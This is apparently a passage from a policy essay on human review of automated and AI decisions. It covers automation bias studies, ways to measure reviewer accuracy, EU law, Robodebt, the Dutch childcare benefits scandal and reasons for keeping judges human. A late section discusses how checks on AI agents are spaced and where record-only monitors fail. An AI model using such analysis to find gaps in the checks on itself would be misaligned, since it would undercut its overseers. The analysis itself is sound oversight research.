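Other experiments find the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at West Point made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. The experiment could not detect the other form of automation bias, in which people miss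 a problem because the system doesn't alert them to it.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some chose alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants using the generic AI followed its advice as readily as those using the fair AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

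Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. The advice still affected whom they chose. People choosing alone had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the term describes only part of the result, because participants ignored much of the advice and were still influenced by its bias.

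A field trial in child protection had a much better outcome. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Workers were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

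Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who were in danger and fewer of those who were not, without investigating more families overall or simply picking those with high scores.

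This trial added a tool to human decisions, whereas a benefits office that adopts AI usually adds human review to a machine's decisions. Grimon and Mills couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, which would have been illegal, so their finding that people with the tool would beat the tool by itself comes from modelling. Still, the contrast with the hiring experiment is informative. The recruiters saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used. The social workers had heard the new allegation, which the algorithm never received, and the algorithm summarised a family history that takes a long time to look up. Each had something to add. (The social workers also had training, colleagues to argue with and real children to think about, so information may not be the whole explanation.)

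The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how well people review its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many office systems have this fault, since approving a refusal takes one click and overturning it means filling in a form.

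### Can a rule requiring review do harm?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies can make things worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that staff keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

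Green makes two arguments, the first of which is that people can't do what these policies require. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions disregarded recommendations to release defendants and detained more people as a result. Explanations of an algorithm's output often increased people's trust in it, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

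The other part concerns politics. Even when reviewers can't catch the errors, the promise of review reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that the worries about errors and bias remain if it is allowed to.

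That dilemma is a little too simple, because a score could reasonably make the difference in a close case without deciding an easy one. But Green is right that the court had no evidence that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

The evidence about people's ability is more mixed than he suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. In several of the nine, members of the public were paid small sums to do tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work they knew. Three other experiments, which gave experts realistic tasks, found only weak signs of bias. The mammogram experiment is an exception to this pattern, since radiologists read mammograms for a living.

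The value of human review depends largely on whether the reviewer can check the system's answer. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. This is convincing for predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can verify on the day of the hearing, but much less so for a benefit claim refused because the system misread a payslip, since the official can check the payslip.

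Better design can also help. An office can ask the reviewer for her own provisional decision before showing her the system's, an approach Green himself lists as promising. The office can also reverse the roles. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for the main US food assistance programme in which caseworkers decide first and a language model then looks for mistakes. A human reviewer examines the flagged cases and returns confirmed errors to the caseworker. This way, nobody has to watch a machine that is nearly always right. But the simulation assumes that a review takes five minutes and corrects 80 percent of the real errors the reviewer sees. At 40 percent, the same reviews would correct half as many errors.

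*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into layers. In its example of automated job interviews, speech recognition makes more errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an interview can disregard the AI's assessment and make her own. A second team watches for patterns across interviews, and a third checks for compliance and proposes repairs. Either team can switch the AI off. Layered oversight suits this kind of problem because a reviewer who sees only one case might well put it down to bad luck.

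None of these designs answers Green's deepest objection, that accurate review of an unjust system makes that system harder to oppose. If a government uses facial recognition to follow protesters, a reviewer who removes false matches makes the surveillance more effective. Green therefore wants agencies to justify the use of an algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that staff can oversee it, and then obtain approval from the public or an elected body. An agency that had to show its reviewers' results before launch would have a strong reason to give them enough time. Approving every small tool this way would be slow, though, and Green limits the process to high-stakes uses.

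### How to tell whether a review works

The obvious figure to collect is the override rate, the share of results that reviewers overturn. A rate near zero over thousands of cases is suspicious, but it could also mean that the system is very good. A higher rate also proves little. If an AI system issues 1,000 refusals and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who overturns those 50 has the same override rate as one who overturns 50 correct refusals.

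| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 10 | 45 |
| Errors remaining | 20 | 90 |

Without review, there would have been 50 errors. A reduces that number by more than half. B nearly doubles it, even though B corrects twice as many wrong refusals as someone picking files at random would.

In general, let *e* be the share of the system's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

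*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of its mistakes, she must overturn fewer than about 4.2 percent of its correct results to reduce the total number of errors. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, her limit falls to about 0.8 percent. A better system therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling mistakes from correct results, and a reviewer who was useful in the first year may do net harm in the third. This calculation counts all errors equally. An office might accept several undeserved payments to prevent one family from losing its rent money, in which case a less precise reviewer would still be worth having.

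The office can estimate *c* by planting errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could mix 50 refusals it knows to be wrong into a month's work, and intercept them before any letter goes out. If reviewers caught 20, the true rate would probably lie between 28 and 54 percent. That range is wide, but it would refute a claim that review catches nearly everything. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including the rare kinds, and staff must not be able to recognise them. The office could measure *f* in the same way, by planting correct refusals in awkward-looking files.

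Time per case is easier to record. A median of 20 seconds proves that reviewers aren't reading the files, but they may not be reading them even if the median is ten minutes. The system could also log whether the reviewer opened the payslips before approving a refusal.

Successful appeals reveal errors that got past both the system and the reviewer. But many wronged claimants never appeal, especially those who are ill, don't read the language well or assume that the computer must be right. An office with few appeals may have accurate decisions or discouraged claimants, so an auditor should also reopen a random sample of uncontested refusals.

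### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

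Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to evade the article by adding a person who approves everything and claiming that it no longer applies. Data protection authorities have rejected this reading. In guidance that Green quotes, European regulators ask for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected another way of avoiding responsibility for a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. The agency gave her the score and explained in general how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

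The Court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe them one and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it binds an organisation even if nobody invokes it.

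The Court based its judgment on what determines the outcome, regardless of whose name is on the letter. By that reasoning, the assessment that an official approves in two minutes could itself be the decision, although the Court was considering two separate companies, not a single office. The Court also left open how much reliance counts as "strong". If a bank follows a score in 70 percent of cases, a lawyer could argue either way. High agreement doesn't prove blind reliance, since a careful reviewer will usually agree with a good system.

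For a benefits office, the practical effect may be small, because Parliament can pass a law authorising automated decisions if the law includes safeguards. According to the Court, these must include at least the chance to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the result. The claimant then gets human review after the refusal, if she knows to ask for it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk systems include those for deciding who receives public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For most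 uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These articles cover information, competence and power. Neither mentions time, unless "support" includes it, and neither sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An office could buy a system with a good override button, train its staff, give them 200 files a day to review, and still have a fair argument that it had complied. A hiring experiment by the Commission's own researchers led the EU Policy Lab (2025) to conclude that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

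### Gaps and crumple zones

Answerability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. This duty often does not match a reviewer's actual role in the decision. For example, everyone may blame a reviewer for a refusal over which the reviewer had no real influence.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" (2004) that learning machines could leave nobody to hold responsible. We normally blame someone for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can say how it will behave, and an operator who ignores the manual becomes responsible instead. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that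 society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

The argument is stronger about blame than about answerability. Even if nobody could predict how a system would behave, it was predictable that someone would choose to use it. The law can also make people pay for harm without proof that they foresaw it, as many countries do with the keepers of dangerous animals. So a legislature can close most of the gap by naming who must explain, correct and compensate, though a claimant who was evicted may still find that nobody feels guilty about it.

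The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the people who built it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying manually at high altitude, lost control.

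In an example Green gives from policing, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system matched him to a shoplifter he didn't resemble. The technology's suppliers blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who said that the investigation had failed and facial recognition had not. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system, used alone, was wrong about 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The detective deserved some blame, since a glance at the two faces might have prevented the arrest. In 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, a policy that a detective had no power to introduce.

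A legislature has four obvious candidates for answerability:

| Who answers | What they control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, who reviews each case | The single case, if the review is effective | Didn't choose the system or the workload |
| The developer | Design, testing and known defects | Doesn't control how an office uses the product |
| The deploying institution | Purchase, staffing, rules and corrections | Pays with public money, so nobody may feel the loss |
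| A named senior official | The decision to start, continue or stop | May have left by the time the harm is clear |

No single candidate is enough, but the claimant should have to deal with only one. The institution is the best choice because it can reopen her case and pay her, and it can then recover money from a developer whose product was defective. She shouldn't have to prove which of them caused the error. (Britain uses a similar order for self-driving cars, where the insurer pays the victim first.)

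If a named official has to sign the decision to deploy the system, and sign again every year after seeing the results for planted errors and appeals, she can't later claim that nobody told her. She also needs the authority to switch the system off, or she will take the blame for failures she can't stop. The operator should answer for carelessness only if the office provided all four conditions of effective review. By that standard, Utah's named prescriber shouldn't answer for a renewal she never saw.

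### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency takes people out of a decision. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and the government adopted it in the 2015 budget to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had yearly figures. The scheme used income averaging, which meant dividing the yearly figure by 26 and comparing the result with what the person had reported.

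An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that this couldn't work because averaging assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then spend the second half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$400 (an invented rule), the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$300 in each of 13 fortnights, and she would get a demand for A$3,900 that she didn't owe.

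Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch would contact employers or ask for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the difference themselves online, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't or couldn't respond, the system used averaged income instead. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. Staff still answered telephones and handled complaints, but the inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, said the system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action".

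Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging alone might not satisfy the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior officials about the errors she saw. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal these decisions to the tribunal's higher level, where the rulings would have been public. The government didn't announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

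The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, judged the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a verdict repeated in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, it found that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Its 57 recommendations included a body to monitor automated decisions across government.

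A 2021 settlement brought the state's refunds, cancelled debts and compensation to roughly A$1.8 billion. Determining which individuals were responsible took longer. The inquiry found that Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In a sealed chapter, it referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, The Standard reported. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body declined to investigate the referrals that year, then reversed its decision in 2025.

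Blame for Robodebt eventually fell on people at the top rather than on frontline staff, but only after a royal commission with the power to compel documents and testimony. By then, several of those blamed had left public service.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not prevent serious harm at the Dutch tax authority. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials received no information about why the model had given a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and judged this discriminatory.

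Much of the harm came from what people did next. Officials stopped payments while they investigated, sometimes for whole groups of parents who had used the same childcare agency. If a parent couldn't document a small part of her costs, the authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year, often tens of thousands of euros. It labelled many parents deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

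In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax authority and ministers, as well as parliament for the harsh legislation and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, after which Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so one part of the state paid another.

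The officials lacked the information to question a score, and their managers and the courts read the law in a way that left them little power to be lenient. The finding that Robodebt lacked a "human element" therefore needs to be interpreted carefully. Having an official review each Australian debt would have helped if the official could demand payslips from an employer and cancel the notice. An official who could only confirm the arithmetic would have approved the student's A$3,900 debt, because the arithmetic was correct.

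### What carries over to AI agents

Neither system resembled a modern AI agent. Robodebt followed fixed rules, and the Dutch model ranked applications without reading documents or writing letters. An agent could have asked the student's employer for her payslips and spared her the debt, but a department determined to save money could have told it not to ask.

Robodebt's rule was simple enough to state in a sentence, so a court could condemn it once for all its victims. If an AI agent misreads one claimant's payslip and another's tenancy agreement, the errors have no common cause, and each claimant may have to prove her own. Lawyers would find it much harder to bring a joint case, and an auditor would need records of what the agent read and did in each claim.

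A language model can write a clear justification for any refusal, which seems to supply the reasons the Dutch reviewers lacked. But the justification may not reflect how the model reached its result, and it may persuade a hurried official more than a bare score would. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language will worsen automation bias, though none of the experiments it reviewed tested this directly. Until someone tests this, an office would be wise to show its reviewers the documents before the explanation.

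The warnings officials ignored would look the same with any technology. Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, and the scheme ran for another 32 months. A statute could require an agency to publish every appeal it loses over an automated decision. After a fixed number of defeats on the same ground, the agency would have to stop making such decisions until it won at a higher level or corrected the system.

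## Reasons for keeping a decision in human hands

Audits, planted errors and published appeals all exist because automated systems make mistakes. If those mistakes became rare enough, a legislature would need another reason to keep people in charge. A reserved function is a function or decision that a rule keeps for people no matter what AI can do. The claim that a function should be reserved is a strong one, because most of the usual reasons for distrusting AI concern what it can't do yet.

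### Reasons that expire

Three common reasons for keeping a decision in human hands are that AI makes errors, that nobody can tell how it reached its answer, and that it fails on unusual cases. These reasons weaken as AI improves, so they can justify keeping a decision with people for years, but not permanently.

People often draw permanent conclusions from tests of current models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected over 90, and judges found "cardinal errors" in their written work. One judge concluded that AI must never "decide for us". The results are a good reason not to let GPT-4.1 or Claude 4 Sonnet, both now old models, decide a procurement appeal, but they don't show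 that AI should never do so.

The argument that unusual cases need human judgment is already somewhat weaker than it was. Legal scholars used to expect machines to miss facts that no rule mentions but any person would find relevant, such as that the dog in a no-dogs restaurant is a guide dog. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes five experiments in which language models judged whether somebody had broken a rule. At least some of the models responded to the rule's wording and purpose much as people do, even in newly written stories.

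Opacity may last longer, though a judge's written reasons may also leave out what influenced her. If researchers learn to verify a model's reasons, the model could become easier to examine than the judge. A statute based on any of these three reasons should therefore include a test or a review date.

### The record of human judges

Reserving a decision for people also preserves the faults of the people who make it now. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, in a paper he co-wrote, describes American criminal justice as inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions and unequal in its effects. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research on judges' moods, including a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where sentences grew longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. It also cites the well-known finding that parole boards grant fewer requests as a session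 wears on and more after a meal. (Critics of that study replied that prisoners without lawyers tend to come last before the break.)

The most influential evidence comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined New York City judges' decisions to jail or release people awaiting trial, using data on about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Under state law, the judges were to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict that. In a simulation, deciding by predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing a larger share of defendants, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9 percent with no more missed dates. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

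Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this partly by using differences between judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record. The researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The algorithm's group did better, because strict judges didn't jail the riskiest people first. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did. This suggests the judges were reacting to details that reveal little about risk.

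Later work suggests that the simulation is a poor forecast of what courts would gain. In "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018), Megan Stevenson examined a Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually went back to their old habits. *Man and machine* describes a comparison between judges and the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score that many American courts use. The score's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions judges made alone, and were too harsh about cash bail. That result is evidence against one crude tool rather than the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built, but courts have mostly bought crude tools.

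Whether algorithms predict better than people also depends on how they are tested. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated an experiment in which members of the public had predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm, and they got the same result. In three other datasets, the algorithm predicted better. Its advantage was largest when people weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get this feedback either.

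Giving judges a risk score but leaving them the decision does not reliably remove bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports an experiment in which judges read descriptions of defendants, some with a risk estimate attached. The estimate raised the probability of prison for poor defendants from 45.8 to 61.2 percent and lowered it for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent.

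Reserving bail decisions for judges can harm defendants. If the true benefit was even half what the New York simulation estimated, about a fifth of the people in jail could have waited for trial at home, with no extra missed hearings. Slow courts also harm people, such as a tenant who waits a year for a judge to order repairs. Anyone who wants to reserve these decisions for judges should either pay for more judges or explain why the defendant and the tenant should bear the harm.

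### An ideal AI judge

A hypothetical AI judge can help identify which reasons for keeping a decision in human hands would still hold if AI became better than people at making it. This judge makes fewer mistakes about facts and law than any human judge, even in unusual cases, and it treats like cases alike. It gives the actual reasons for its rulings and answers a defendant's questions for as long as she likes.

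No court has anything like this. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) found no country in which AI replaces judges, although China's "smart courts" use it to draft decisions in simple cases. The Ljubljana Statement, which European administrative judges issued in May 2025, declares that AI "should never replace human judges". (Judges are hardly neutral on that question, but they may still be right.)

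The description doesn't specify who chose the AI judge, who can change it, or which values it applies. Any argument that still works against using the AI judge must rest on one of these points or on the fact that it isn't a person.

### Democratic authorisation

A court can take away a person's home or liberty without their consent. This kind of power requires a mandate that citizens have given and can withdraw, and skill is not a substitute for one. Even a brilliant barrister has no right to pass sentence without that mandate, and the same reasoning applies to an ideal AI judge.

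A legislature could give software the right to judge cases by passing a statute. In most countries, judges get their authority from the law and an appointment, not an election, and it isn't obvious why software couldn't get it the same way. The argument that software has no right to judge therefore fails as a reason to keep human judges, but it does show that the legislature must keep the decision to delegate, the terms of the delegation and the power to end it.

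In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They argue that an AI system serving human purposes can automate execution and routine checking, but people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise its goals. Their conclusion follows almost directly from their decision to consider only systems that serve human purposes. They leave society to judge whether the people setting the goals have any right to do so.

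A legislature can also lose this authority without voting to give it up. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, warn that dependence on private AI moves policymaking into procurement contracts, over which the public has no say. In their example, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The company and the department were fighting over a question that Congress could have settled. A statute authorising an AI judge would also need to cover the supplier's updates, or the next version would decide cases without anyone having approved it.

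### Reasons and blame

Suppose an AI judge sends a woman to prison for burglary. The philosopher Antony Duff argued in *Trials and Punishments* (1986) that a trial calls the defendant to answer for a wrong, and that punishment communicates condemnation to her. If that is right, the condemnation arguably has to come from someone who understands the wrong, owes her reasons and would deserve blame for condemning her unjustly. Software meets at most part of that description, so on this view it couldn't properly punish her, however good its rulings were.

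Some of this is easy to provide. By assumption, the AI judge gives the defendant its true reasons, and a statute can name an official to answer for the ruling. But legislation cannot make the AI judge feel ashamed of wrongly jailing her.

Innocent defendants might reasonably ask how that shame benefits them. If human judges wrongly convict 20 defendants in 1,000 and the AI would wrongly convict 5, then keeping human judges sends 15 more innocent people to prison so that a person can condemn them, and it is hard to tell them that this respects their dignity.

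A defender of human judges could reply that the right to a human judge belongs to the defendant, so she should choose. American defendants can often give up a jury trial and have a judge decide the case instead. An innocent defendant would probably pick the AI. But a defendant held in jail wouldn't be choosing freely if she had to wait nine months for a human judge.

This reason therefore still supports a right to ask for a human judge, with enough judges to make the right usable. It is strongest where the state condemns people and much weaker for a parking fine or the renewal of a benefit. It is also different from the wish for individual attention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists moral and legitimacy reasons for preferring human decisions, but adds that algorithms can be far more complex than traditional legal rules. An AI judge might therefore give a defendant a more individual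 sentence than a person who must follow a sentencing table.

### Choices between values

An AI judge's greater accuracy is an advantage only on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a defendant was in the house on the night of a burglary. There may be no right answer to whether a court should jail ten people who would have come back, in order to prevent one missed hearing, and citizens disagree about it in good faith. A bail algorithm can rank defendants by risk, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable for release. If expertise can't settle such a question, the people who live with the answer should settle it, through representatives they can replace.

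One objection to leaving these choices to human judges is that they decide according to their own values, so a defendant's liberty depends partly on who is sitting that day. An AI judge could apply one standard that the legislature had chosen, which looks more democratic. The objection is right for values that a legislature can state in advance, such as an acceptable rate of missed hearings.

The law deliberately leaves many other values open. Courts ask whether a driver, a landlord or a police officer behaved "reasonably", and no statute lists the answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots' answers broadly tracked human opinion, but they varied less and were more favorable to the government and corporations. They agreed most closely with those of participants who were white, male,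 older and more educated. Patel and colleagues consider these findings preliminary.

An engineer could correct such a leaning, but first someone would have to decide how much sympathy for corporations is reasonable, which is the same open question as before. *Generative Gap Filling* found that people disagree about legal questions much more than AI models do. Agreement is welcome when a question has a right answer, but when it has none, dissenting judges tell the public that the law could have been decided differently. A court of identical models would not produce those dissents.

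This argument holds even if the AI is an ideal judge, but it applies to only part of a court's work. Humans would set standards and make the first rulings on questions that the law has left open. AI could then apply the settled answers.

### Decisions nobody can undo

Some argue that a person should check a decision before it takes effect if it can't be corrected afterward, because every decision-maker is sometimes wrong. For example, an appeal can't help someone whom the state has already executed, or deported to a country where she was killed.

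Li and colleagues also want a check before any serious irreversible action, and they give a formula for spacing checks during long tasks. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that the earlier ones were. The longest run of steps whose chance of being entirely correct is sure to stay at or above a target *τ* is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

If each step in preparing a deportation is 99 percent reliable, an AI system could take 5 steps between checks and still have a 95 percent chance of getting them all right. At 99.9 percent reliability, it could take 51. More reliable AI therefore needs fewer checks during the preparation, but it still needs one before the aeroplane leaves.

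The formula doesn't require the checker to be human, and a human checking an ideal AI judge might make matters worse. Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. One reply is to limit the checker's powers. If she can delay or stop a deportation but never order one, most of her mistakes can be corrected later.

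Another reply is that the record may omit facts the decision depends on. Li and colleagues prove that when two cases differ in fact but leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the records can't be right about both. A deportee's file, for example, may look the same whether or not a militia took her village last week. A second AI system reading the same file won't help, but a phone call might, though an AI system could also make that call.

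If a decision can't be reversed, there is good reason to delay it, seek outside information and keep the power to stop it, even when the AI judge is ideal. But irreversibility is a reason to use human checkers only as long as they notice things that the available AI systems miss, so most of this case for keeping the decision in human hands is temporary.

### Officials who can refuse

Replacing officials with AI removes people who might refuse an unlawful order. A country should therefore keep people in enough posts to obstruct such orders, even if AI would do the daily work better.

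People have a poor record of refusing unlawful orders. Historians know of only one German judge, Lothar Kreyssig, who openly tried to stop the Nazi programme of killing disabled patients. An ideal AI judge would know the law at least as well as Kreyssig's colleagues did and would have no career to protect, so it might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than they did.

It would do so only until a minister had it altered. Suppose instead that he needs 40 human judges to jail his opponents, that each has only a 10 percent chance of refusing publicly, and that each decides independently. The chance that none of the 40 refuses is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. With 5 judges it is 59 percent. (Fear spreads, so real judges are less independent than this, and one refusal may not stop anything.)

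A statute could require several institutions to approve any change to the AI judge. That would help only if those institutions employed people willing to withhold approval. Suppliers can also refuse, as Anthropic did, but a company may comply to protect its revenue, and a government can look for another supplier.

The thought experiment weakens this reason the least of the five, because the reason doesn't depend on accuracy. It also doesn't require a person to decide every case. A court could let AI handle most cases while keeping enough human judges working to try those in which the government prosecutes its critics.

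### Work that the US government may not contract out

American policy already reserves some public decisions, although it protects them from private companies and not from machines. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) gives agencies two tests, and work that meets either must stay with federal employees:

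- The nature of the function. Exercising the state's sovereign power is governmental however little discretion it involves. The letter's examples include arresting a person and sentencing a convict to prison.
- The exercise of discretion. Work is governmental if it commits the government to one course of action among several, unless existing policy limits the choice and officials effectively oversee it.

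Contractors may still gather information, draft and recommend. But the letter forbids work so extensive, or so close to the finished product, that it would "effectively preempt" the official's decision. It also directs agencies to consider whether lack of time will limit the official's power of approval. Although the letter is about contractors, this concern fits the official with 200 refusals a day fairly well. For functions critical to its mission, an agency must also keep enough capable staff to carry on if a contractor fails.

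The stated purpose is for officials who answer to the President and must follow conduct laws to make decisions of significant public interest. This combines two reasons, democratic authorisation and answerability, and both apply even if contractors would do the work well.

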